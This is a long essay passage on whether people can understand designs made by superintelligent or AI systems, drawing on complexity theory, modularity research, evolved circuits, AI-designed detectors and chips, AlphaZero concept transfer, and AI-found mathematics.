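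A short statement doesn't guarantee a short argument either, because even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are unimaginably long. This follows from work that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel in the 1930s. Suppose somebody found a formula for the maximum length of a theorem's shortest proof, such as "every theorem of *n* symbols has a proof of at most 2^*n* symbols". A computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by testing every possible proof up to that length. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement of ordinary mathematics. So any such formula that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows, must fail for some theorem.

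Gödel also noticed that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. A proof that is far too long to read may therefore become short enough to read for someone who accepts a new axiom. Mathematicians often find shorter proofs without new axioms, as happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped to find in November 2026.

Manheim's reply to Gwern, that even a superintelligence could not search everything, also applies to unimaginably long proofs. Bennett's "slow growth law" makes part of this precise. A fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, though one that uses chance has a small probability of doing so. In Bennett's example, a flask of sterile broth will not quickly become a bacterial culture unless someone adds a bacterium. Similarly, a designer can produce a deep design only by doing a long calculation, starting with something deep, or being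 very lucky.

Manheim also pointed out that people rarely need the best possible solution. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every set of cities, but travelling salesmen easily find routes that are good enough. A simple rule, such as "go next to the nearest town you haven't visited", may produce a near-best route, while any explanation of why the best route is best may be at least as long as the search that found it. So a superintelligence that settled for good solutions might produce more understandable ones. This would not always work, since some problems seem almost as hard to solve approximately as exactly.

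The limits on a superintelligence are not reassuring, because they are far beyond the limits on people. A person doing one step a second would need about 2.7 million years to repeat what a computer doing a billion steps a second does in a day. Manheim's reply rules out impossible designs, but it does not rule out the worrying ones, which need more calculation than people could ever follow but no more than a large data centre can carry out.

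### What the designer already knows

The length of a description also depends on what the reader already knows. "Make a béchamel and fold in the cheese" is enough for a cook, but someone who has never cooked needs a page of instructions. Mathematicians account for this with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object when the computer already has other information.

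This gives a surprisingly small limit for designs that come from AI. Suzuki and Wang describe a language model as a program that takes a prompt and a string of random digits and turns them into an output. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore recreate a design exactly by giving the model the same prompt and the same random digits. In symbols, if *K*(design | model) is the complexity of the design for someone who has the model, then, apart from a small constant:

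*K*(design | model) ≤ length of the prompt + number of random bits

Computers usually calculate their "random" digits from a short starting number called a seed. A prompt of 200 words takes about 9,600 bits and a seed might take 64. Together they would fill less than half a page, even if the design was a program with a million lines. If the model also ran experiments or read documents while designing, the description would have to include the results and the documents too. It would also have to include any truly random digits the model used, though these often only determine which of several equally good options the model chose.

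So when people find a design baffling, it is often because they lack the designer's background knowledge. The design itself may not contain a vast amount of information. Apart from the prompt, the experiments and chance, everything in it comes from what the designer knew and what it calculated from that knowledge. Someone who looked at the half page without the model would have learned almost nothing about the program.

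The same point appears in one of the small corrections in Suzuki and Wang's theorem. They assume a fixed program that interprets explanations, and the correction grows with the length of that program. If the program contained an encyclopaedia, the correction would be very large and the theorem would barely constrain the explanation. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a well-informed reader could understand a system from a short text that would mean nothing to anyone else.

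Background knowledge may be far longer than any one design, but people have to learn it only once. A thousand bridges can share the same theory of forces. Similarly, Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow for anyone who has it. A good textbook does something like this, so the best thing a superintelligence could give people might be a textbook that makes the next thousand designs easy to follow.

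People could not always work out the missing knowledge from the design alone. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if finding a near-shortest program for it from the object itself would take an enormous amount of calculation. An encrypted page of English looks like random noise without the key. A design could similarly follow a simple principle that the designer could state in a sentence but nobody else could discover by taking the design apart. People would depend on the designer to tell them the principle, but could then test whether it fitted the design.

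### Explaining one property

People often do not need to understand everything a design does. Suppose a lift has a controller with 20 on-or-off inputs, one of which reports whether the door is open. The door is closed in 524,288 of the possible input combinations, and the controller's outputs for those might follow no pattern. A complete description would then take about 22 pages of solid code. But if the door switch is wired into the motor's power line, so that opening the door cuts off the current, one sentence explains why the lift cannot move with its door open, even though the controller as a whole has no short description.

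Rao suggests defining an explanation for each purpose by specifying which inputs matter, how much error is acceptable and what kinds of explanation will do. A regulator auditing a system needs a different explanation from a person who wants to know why it turned down their loan. For the lift, the inputs that matter are those with the door open, and the acceptable error is zero. An explanation that was wrong for even one of those inputs would not be good enough, because a passenger might be standing in the doorway when that input occurred.

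An explanation can be approximate, as long as it errs on the safe side. An engineer can give a much shorter explanation of why a bridge is strong enough by calculating its strength as if every beam were weaker than it really is. The calculation would not predict the load at which the bridge collapses, and it would leave out most of what makes the bridge good. But if it shows that the weakened bridge would carry 40 tonnes, a 30-tonne lorry can cross the real one.

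Some important properties may not have explanations this short. Whether a drug will cause cancer in 20 years may depend on how it affects hundreds of processes in the body, and no single part of the drug plays the role of the door switch. Even the lift's one-sentence explanation is true only because the power line is the motor's only source of energy. If the controller could also start the motor from a battery, the explanation would be false, and people would have to study the 22 pages.

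## Why do modules help people understand, and would a superintelligence use them?

The lift's power line is a narrow interface, so people can confirm that the door switch works while ignoring almost everything else in the controller.

Interfaces can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to understand a design. Suppose an electrician wires the panel of 20 switches in four groups of five, and each group sends the lamp a single on-or-off signal. Each group has 32 settings, and the four signals can reach the lamp in 16 combinations. Someone who can see the signals therefore needs 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 tests to learn everything the panel does, compared with 1,048,576 without the groups.

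This wiring also rules out most of what a panel could do. For example, the lamp can no longer follow the majority of its switches, because one on-or-off signal cannot encode how many of five switches are on. If each group sent that number instead, the lamp would have to respond to 6^4 = 1,296 combinations, and the full set of tests would grow to 1,424. So a design can have a very short explanation, as majority rule does, and still not fit into modules with narrow interfaces.

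Modules also help with larger designs. Checking all of the nearly two million pairs of pieces in the million-line program would take a team of ten almost 17 years. Suppose its programmers put the pieces into modules of ten, put those into larger modules of ten, and so on, and let each piece or module directly affect only the others in its own group. That leaves 9,991 pairs, which the same team could check in about a month. Doubling the length of the program would then only roughly double the number of pairs.

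Modules reduce the work only if their interfaces are complete. If one piece can overwrite memory that a distant piece uses, the team is back to checking two million pairs. Even with complete interfaces, a system made of safe modules may be unsafe.

### Simon's two watchmakers

Modules can help the people who build a design as well as the people who read it. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so Hora loses only the unfinished subassembly when a customer calls.

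Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of steps a watchmaker must complete in a row, the average number of steps needed, including the wasted ones, is:

(1 / (1 − *p*)^*n* − 1) / *p*

Tempus needs 1,000 steps in a row, which takes about 2.3 million steps on average. Hora needs ten in a row, which takes 10.6 steps, and must do this 111 times (100 small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the watch itself). That comes to about 1,170 steps. At five seconds a step, Hora finishes a watch in an hour and 40 minutes, while Tempus needs more than a year of eight-hour days.

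Tempus is therefore about 2,000 times slower. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts. The correction makes little difference to his argument, and he did not want readers to take the number seriously.

By the same formula, Tempus is faster than Hora whenever interruptions are rarer than about one in 5,000 steps. With no interruptions, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110, because Hora has to join the subassemblies together. A superintelligence that seldom made mistakes or lost its place might likewise work faster without modules.

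Simon's other example applies even to a designer that never makes mistakes. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, which would take a machine making a billion attempts a second about 1,600 years. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500 attempts. Solving a problem in parts is so much quicker that any designer would do it where possible. But this works only if the burglar can recognise each dial's correct setting without knowing the others.

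Simon used a building to explain what makes a system easy to study in parts. The outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms. The rooms then even out over several days, and each affects the others only through its temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough, so a building with ten rooms of ten cubicles needs only ten. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, because interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts.

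Only a tiny share of imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but Simon thought they were common in nature. One reason is that complex things evolve much faster when they can be assembled from stable parts. He also suggested that these systems may seem common partly because people overlook systems without such parts, or fail to understand them, since following them would take too much memory and calculation. He thought the first reason was at least half the truth. To the extent that the second is also true, a superintelligence could find and use systems that people have missed.

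### What a module should hide

The benefit also depends on where a designer puts the boundaries between modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes a version of each line beginning with each of its words in turn, and lists all the versions alphabetically.

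The obvious division has one module for each step, such as reading, shifting, sorting and printing. But all of these modules depend on how the computer stores the lines, so a programmer who changes the storage has to change every module. Parnas instead made each module hide one decision that might later change. Only one module depends on how the lines are stored, and the others call it to get a particular letter of a particular word. A programmer can then change the storage by rewriting that module alone.

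Parnas also thought his version was easier to understand, though he called this a subjective judgement. In the step-by-step version, someone reading the printing module must also know something about how the sorting and shifting modules work, because the tables it prints from don't make sense otherwise.

Both versions could become the same running program. People need the modules to understand and change the program, but the computer doesn't. Keeping them separate while the program runs can slow it down, since the modules must constantly pass requests to one another. Parnas proposed a tool that would merge them in the final code, where the boundaries might no longer be visible. If a superintelligence handed over only finished code, people might find no modules in it even if the designer had used them, so they should ask for the working documents too.

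### Search and design

Alex Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, argues that some ways of making things never produce such documents. Flint uses "search" for any process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score best, such as evolution or the training of a neural network. Flint uses "design" for a process that alternates between construction and factoring, which means rearranging what has been built into parts with short descriptions.

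Flint observed this while writing a small program over about five hours. One part had to keep checking with a server whether a slow job had finished, and give up after a time limit. Flint moved that code into its own function, which the rest of the program could use without repeating the details. Flint calls a description that lets people use code this way a "helpful story", which must be both simple and accurate. By "simple" Flint means short for someone who has particular concepts, as a recipe is short for a cook.

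Stories can also be wrong. Flint once spent some time trying to fix the login because the server had returned an error code that usually means the caller lacks permission. This server also returned that code for projects that did not exist yet.

A search is scored only on whether its product works, so it need not divide that product into modules. Flint adds that most possible designs are tangled, so a process that does not aim for clarity will usually produce a tangled one. A car is designed as separate systems that its manual can describe, whereas after centuries of study biologists still do not fully understand trees, which are a product of evolutionary search. But search has produced programs that tell cats from dogs, and when Flint wrote, nobody knew how to design one. Flint therefore wanted researchers to automate design so that it could compete with search.

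A commenter objected that an explanation can be a training target, because researchers who have a method for inspecting finished systems can reward a system during training for doing well on that inspection. Flint had described an early attempt at something similar. Mike Wu and colleagues trained neural networks on medical tasks so that a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, would give nearly the same answers. On one task the tree and the network agreed in about 85–90% of test cases. Flint found this disappointing because the training made only the network's answers resemble the tree's. The network could still reach them in a completely different way, and the tree was no help when the two disagreed.

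Another commenter raised the idea of searching for a machine and its story together. Flint replied that a search process doesn't understand how its products work, so it has no basis for judging whether a story about them is faithful.

That reply seems too strong. Stories can be scored for faithfulness even if the search that produces them understands nothing. For example, testers could give someone only the story, alter one part of the machine, and ask them to predict what will happen. A story that merely sounded right would often lead to a wrong prediction. The search might still find stories that worked for the alterations in the test but failed for others, so the quality of the stories would depend on the quality of the tests.

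A superintelligence might also design things in Flint's sense even if people had created it by search, since evolution is a search and it produced engineers. Whether the superintelligence divided its designs into modules would then depend on what it gained by doing so.

### When modules appear by themselves

Living things suggest that even a blind search like evolution can produce modules. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, gives several examples. Many parts of proteins still work when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. But when programmers imitate evolution on a computer, by making random changes to designs and keeping the best, the results are usually not modular. The difference must come from something the simulations leave out.

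In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that modules evolve because goals change. They evolved simulated circuits with four inputs. The goal might at first be to detect whether the first two inputs differed and the last two did as well. After 20 generations they replaced the "and" with "or", and they kept switching between the two. Circuits evolved for a fixed goal became tangled, while those evolved for the alternating goal developed a module for each comparison. Each switch then required only a change in how the modules were joined.

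*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) explains that a fixed goal can even destroy modules. A simulation that starts with a modular network and keeps the same goal soon adds connections that improve the score but blur the boundaries between modules. The study also found that bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. This correlation fits the theory but cannot show that the changes produced the modules.

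Penalising connections can produce modules without changing the goal. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image each contained one of certain patterns. A network's score was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. In half the trials, selection used only this score. In the other half, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, though this affected the outcome only a quarter of the time.

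After 25,000 generations, the researchers measured how much larger a share of each network's connections fell within groups than chance would produce. Two equal groups with no connections between them would score 0.5. Networks evolved with a penalty for connections typically scored 0.42, and the others 0.18. The most modular way of splitting each network in two put the left and right inputs in different parts in 56% of the trials with the penalty and in none without it.

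Penalizing connections also improved the results. The typical network with the penalty answered every image correctly, while the typical network without it got 98% right. When the researchers changed the task from "both halves" to "either half", networks that had mastered the old task typically adapted in three generations with the penalty and 65 without it. The reverse change took 12 generations with the penalty and about 220 without it.

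Clune and colleagues also found many tangled networks with perfect scores, so their result doesn't show that modular designs are better than all others. The existence of these networks is partly why selection for performance alone did not produce modules. They note that the best possible tangled design is generally thought to beat the best possible modular one. Penalizing connections helped because the search was imperfect, and it had less to adjust in networks with fewer connections. A superintelligence might search well enough that the penalty would no longer help.

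Later experiments broadly support the role of connection costs. Clune and colleagues report that another group read an early version of their paper and found the same effect in computer chip design. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also lead networks to evolve modules made of smaller modules, like Hora's. Without the cost, networks did not evolve this hierarchy, even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchy also helped networks adapt, even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

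Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, argue that modules can also arise when a network of genes must gain a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one, as happens when one set of genes builds several kinds of tissue. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) reports simulations in which adding a second pattern raised the average modularity score from about −0.2 to 2.5 (on a different scale from Clune's). The rise was greater in networks with fewer connections.

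But changing goals do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated hosts that had to keep changing to escape parasites. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, or when the parasites affected only half of the relevant genes. The goals in Kashtan and Alon's experiment shared the same two comparisons, so a module for each stayed useful when the goal changed. If goals change in some other way, there may be no module that stays useful.

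All these networks are tiny, and random changes are a crude way to design anything, so we cannot use these experiments to predict what a superintelligence would do. But the experiments do show that whether a design has modules depends on the pressures its designer faces, and that intelligence alone does not guarantee modules.

### The pressures on a superintelligence

A superintelligence would still face some of these pressures. Connections would still need wires, which take up space and carry signals at a limited speed. If a pump broke in a power station, replacing the pump would still be cheaper than replacing the station. A part that has worked in a thousand earlier machines also has a track record that a new part lacks.

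Modules also let designers work separately. Gabriel (2008), in *Design Beyond Human Abilities*, traces the modules in software back to Parnas's search for a way to divide work among people so that they would hardly need to talk to each other. A superintelligence might run as thousands of copies, which would also have to divide the work. But copies with the same knowledge could exchange a vast amount of detail very quickly, so they might work well with much wider interfaces between modules.

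Other pressures work against modules. An airliner's wing is usually also its fuel tank, because a separate tank inside the wing would add weight. Since the wing does both jobs, engineers who change its structure must also think about leaks. Each saving like this makes a design harder to manage, so people accept only some of them. A designer that could keep track of many more dual-purpose parts might merge parts wherever that improved the design. If it could redesign the whole thing in an afternoon, it would also have less reason to prepare for changing goals.

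Even a superintelligence would probably divide very large designs into modules, because the number of pairs of pieces grows much faster than the number of pieces. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would take about 16 years to check every pair in a design with a billion pieces. But it could check every pair in a design with a million pieces in under ten minutes, so it would have little reason to divide a module of that size further. A person who spent ten minutes on each pair would need about 42 million years of full-time work to check the same module.

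### Modules that match no human concept

Smaller modules might not help either, if people don't know what they are for. Clune and colleagues knew where to look for modules because they had chosen a task with a left half and a right half. Even so, the inputs did not divide neatly in 44% of the trials with a connection cost. They also tried a task that cannot be divided this way, detecting whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The connection cost still made the networks more modular, though less so than on the divisible task. Some groups of connections may therefore exist because the connection cost favors short connections, and may not correspond to any part of the problem that a person could name.

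Many biological parts are easy to see but hard to describe. Gabriel points out that a surgeon can separate a liver from the rest of the body, but the liver does many things, whereas engineers expect a module to do one thing or a few related ones. Cells do not fit this idea of a module either. A membrane separates each cell from its surroundings, but proteins sticking through it reveal what is happening inside, and immune cells can make an unhealthy cell destroy itself. A biologist who treated the membrane as a complete barrier would misunderstand how the body controls disease.

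People could specify the size of each module and require interfaces in terms they already understand, such as temperatures, forces or sums of money, rather than accept whatever modules a superintelligence finds convenient. These requirements would harm some designs more than others. Building a watch from subassemblies, as Hora does, takes only 11% more steps than building it without them when the telephone never rings, and many customers would accept that for a watch they could repair. But physicists lose some of the advantage of the neural networks that identify top quarks when they replace them with a few familiar quantities. If a design's whole advantage lay in connections that familiar quantities leave out, forcing it into human modules would remove the reason for using it.

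## Have people understood the circuits, instruments and games that machines have mastered?

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a computer search for a circuit without requiring any modules. The circuit had to distinguish a low tone of 1,000 cycles a second from a high one of 10,000, by putting out five volts for one and zero for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports that the search used a corner of 100 cells on a 4,096-cell chip that a computer can rewire in an instant. The circuit had no clock to time the tones with, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of a tone lasts very roughly 100,000 times as long.

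The computer began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that control those cells. It loaded each setting onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored the output. It then made 50 new settings by combining the better ones and adding random changes. The best circuit in the first batch put out five volts for every tone. By about the 4,100th round, the best circuit's output switched cleanly when the tone changed. The 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

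To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant, one after another, and undid any change that made the circuit perform worse. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some cells had no wired path to the output, but holding their outputs constant still made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

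The circuit was sensitive to its conditions, though less so than its reputation suggests. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the search, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, but another circuit from the final batch came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more rounds of the search produced a perfect one. The best circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

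Explaining the circuit took much longer than producing it. By 1999 investigators had found that it becomes inactive almost as soon as the input voltage rises, and stays inactive until the voltage drops again. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the drop, the output depends on how long the voltage was high. The investigators could find nothing that kept time while the circuit was inactive. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips worked.

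The investigators did explain most of the rest. When the voltage drops, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in one of two ways, and the other parts turn that small difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells sit beside wires where the timing is delicate. But they could only guess what stored the length of the pulse, perhaps a charge that slowly built up somewhere in the silicon. Their partial explanation was still useful. Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which a short test would miss. Since every pulse resets Thompson's whole circuit, they could say that such a failure was very unlikely.

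Other evolved circuits were no easier to understand. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved circuits to oscillate, and one did so by picking up radio signals from a nearby computer. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), later attempts to analyse even the circuits that worked within the rules often failed.

### Wireless chips

Wireless chips contain patterns of metal that steer, split and combine radio signals. *Does This Count as Alien Technology?* explains that engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions, which leaves most possible shapes untried. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from the behaviour they wanted. They trained neural networks to predict how a shape would carry signals, which engineers normally calculate with slow simulations, and used the predictions to find suitable shapes.

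The method produces a design in minutes, and the designs work in real hardware. The same Princeton University group had already made an amplifier this way, and *Deep learning based inverse designed millimeter wave passives* (2023) reports that the amplifier handled several billion bits a second. But when Princeton announced the 2024 results, Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said that the shapes look random and that people cannot really understand them.

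This matters less than it would for most designs, because the metal patterns connect to the rest of the circuit through only a few ports, where signals enter and leave. If a pattern has four ports, a four-by-four table describes everything it does to those signals at any one frequency. An engineer can measure the 16 entries and use the pattern without knowing why its shape produces them. The table leaves out anything that does not pass through a port, such as a signal that leaks into the next component, so the engineer has to test for leaks separately.

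Such designs don't have to be as fragile as Thompson's circuit. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes microwave components, designed by a similar method, that still perform well when manufacturing varies slightly. That makes them more reliable but no easier to explain. Engineers have little reason to spend weeks on an explanation, since they can measure the components and use them without one.

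### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have more reason to want explanations of the instruments they build. Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measuring changes in length smaller than the width of a proton. Its builders made the first detection more than 20 years after construction began, so they could not test every promising design by building it.

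Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better detector layouts with a program called Urania. They started with a grid of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters so general that some settings turn it into LIGO and others into instruments nobody has considered. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. The program adjusted all the settings at once to make a simulated detector more sensitive, removed components that made no difference, and repeated this. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

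For comparison, the physicists had a computer optimise more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, for the same frequencies, so any remaining advantage had to come from a better layout. They report 50 designs that beat Voyager, although their breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector that can detect collisions 4.1 times as far away covers 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space, so it might observe about 69 times as many.

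All these gains come from simulations, and the program exploited gaps in how the physicists measured sensitivity. When they tested too few frequencies, it produced detectors with narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies, so they tested 100 in each range. They also found that heat in the mirror coatings would cause far too much noise in some of the simplified designs, which they had to optimise again with longer light paths. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists other effects that the simulations still omit, such as thermal vibration in the mirrors' suspensions, and says that including them might change which layouts are best.

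Rana Adhikari, one of the physicists, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people could not comprehend the program's first designs at all. Even after the team had simplified the designs, it needed months to understand one that sends the light through an extra three-kilometre cavity before it reaches the sensor. The team connected the cavity with a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

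Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. In the design for detecting exploding stars, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only ten grams, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold. The physicists tested this by giving the simulated mirrors infinite mass, so that light could no longer move them, and the amplification disappeared. They also tested the unusual L-shaped arrangement of arms in the general-purpose design. Replacing it with Voyager's arrangement did not change how the detector responded to gravitational waves, so the arrangement does not explain why the response differs from Voyager's.

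The design for neutron stars was the least intuitive of the three. To make it simple enough to explain, the physicists had to accept half the sensitivity. Their explanation therefore covers the simplified detector, which is still good, but not everything that made the original better.

The team has some understanding of the other designs, because most of those it examined share the L-shaped arrangement. But the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* reports that many of the program's tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers. At three months per design, one team would need more than 12 years to explain all 50. The work would probably go faster, since a trick that explains one design may help with the next.

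Krenn's group has had quicker results with small experiments on particles of light. One program produced a simpler design for entangling two particles that had never met, so that measurements of one are correlated with measurements of the other. Krenn was sure the design was wrong. His group then found that it relied on an idea from another branch of optics, and confirmed mathematically that it would work. A team in China built it in 2024.

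How a program presents its designs also greatly affects how easily people understand them. Scientific American reports that Krenn and colleagues needed days or weeks to understand the output of an early program, MELVIN, but understood the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once. THESEUS represents each experiment as a diagram of points and lines, which people can read directly. Once the group understood one of MELVIN's solutions, they could immediately extend it to other cases, which is good evidence that they had really understood it.

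### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in the numbers inside its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players do not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

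Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers assumed that a concept lay behind the preference. Suppose **z**⁺ₜ is the list of numbers inside the network after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and **z**⁻ₜ is the list after *t* moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights **v** such that, at every step:

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

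The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, so **v** gives every position a score. A concept such as "my pieces are active" should score at least as high at every step of the preferred continuation as in the alternative. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also minimized the total size of the weights, which makes most of them zero and ties the concept to only a few of the network's numbers.

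The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured knowledge that the program had acquired late in its training. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes how they then filtered the candidate concepts. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it improved on new examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for those concepts about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games. About 17 of every thousand candidates remained.

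The four players included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

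| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Every player improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the second test. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

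One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still have the better position. Grandmasters have long known how to provoke pawn moves, but the one who saw this puzzle chose a more natural bishop move. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

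Another lesson, about valuing space and active pieces above extra material, failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but not in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be especially hard, or that the player needed more examples. They think the program differs from people mainly in which familiar ideas it gives the most weight in a given position.

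The study shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has learned, but it doesn't show how much. The researchers chose concepts that another program could learn from examples. The 97.6% of candidates they discarded don't measure what people cannot learn, since many may have applied to only one position or meant nothing at all.

### Programs written by AI

AI-written software should be easier to understand than a random-looking metal pattern, since AI systems write in the same programming languages as people and can add comments. But people may still not understand it, because they did not have to work it out themselves.

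Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published a randomised trial of this in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with a code library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz on the ideas they had just used, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with the assistant finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant conceptual questions did much better in the quiz than those who let it write everything.

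The tasks were simple enough for any of the programmers to understand, so the difference came from how the programmers worked. The trial was small and tested people learning a new tool, and experienced engineers who review code carefully might do better. But the problem could be worse in a large program. When people write a million lines, at least one person once knew why each part was there, but if an AI writes them, there may be parts that no one ever understood. A more direct test would give engineers two programs that do the same job, one written by people and one by an AI, and measure how long they take to find faults planted in each.

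### Which designs get explained

People mostly explained the parts of these designs that matched ideas they already had. People studying Thompson's circuit made the most progress where it behaved like ordinary logic, and got stuck on a property of the silicon that circuit diagrams don't include. The detector team found an old Russian theory, and the grandmasters learned new uses for familiar manoeuvres. This could mean that good designs mostly recombine known ideas, or that experts who look for known ideas find those and miss the rest.

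Changing one part at a time helps to separate these possibilities. If the amplification had remained when the physicists gave the mirrors infinite mass, their explanation would have been wrong. The simulation let them change the mirrors and nothing else. People studying Thompson's circuit lacked that control, because attaching a probe sometimes stopped the circuit working.

It is hard to tell from published cases how often people succeed, because a team that fails to explain a design may have nothing to publish. If 20 teams tried and only the three that succeeded published, readers would see three successes out of three. Journalists have the opposite bias, since a baffling design makes a better story than one that engineers quickly understood. They rarely report how hard anyone tried to understand the baffling designs.

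The detector designs offer a way around both problems because Krenn and colleagues have made the whole collection public. Physicists could pick ten designs at random, agree in advance how long to spend on each and what would count as an explanation, and then report all ten results.

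## Have people come to understand the mathematics that AI has found?

Mathematics is a fairer test than detectors or chips. In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and many experts tried to understand the solutions at once. Because the problems are so famous, a failure to understand a solution is also news, and the published cases are less likely to be skewed towards successes.

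### From first proof to textbook

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages. Somebody generates a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody writes an exposition that other people can follow. Other mathematicians then digest the proof, working out why it succeeds and using its ideas in their own research. Finally, the result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, often with a better proof than the original. Tao considers this last stage, canonicalization, the slowest and most valuable.

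AI has sped up generating and verifying proofs much more than the later stages. In August 2026 Tao warned of "proof indigestion", in which correct proofs pile up faster than people can write up, referee or absorb them. He thought there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and three months later there was one.

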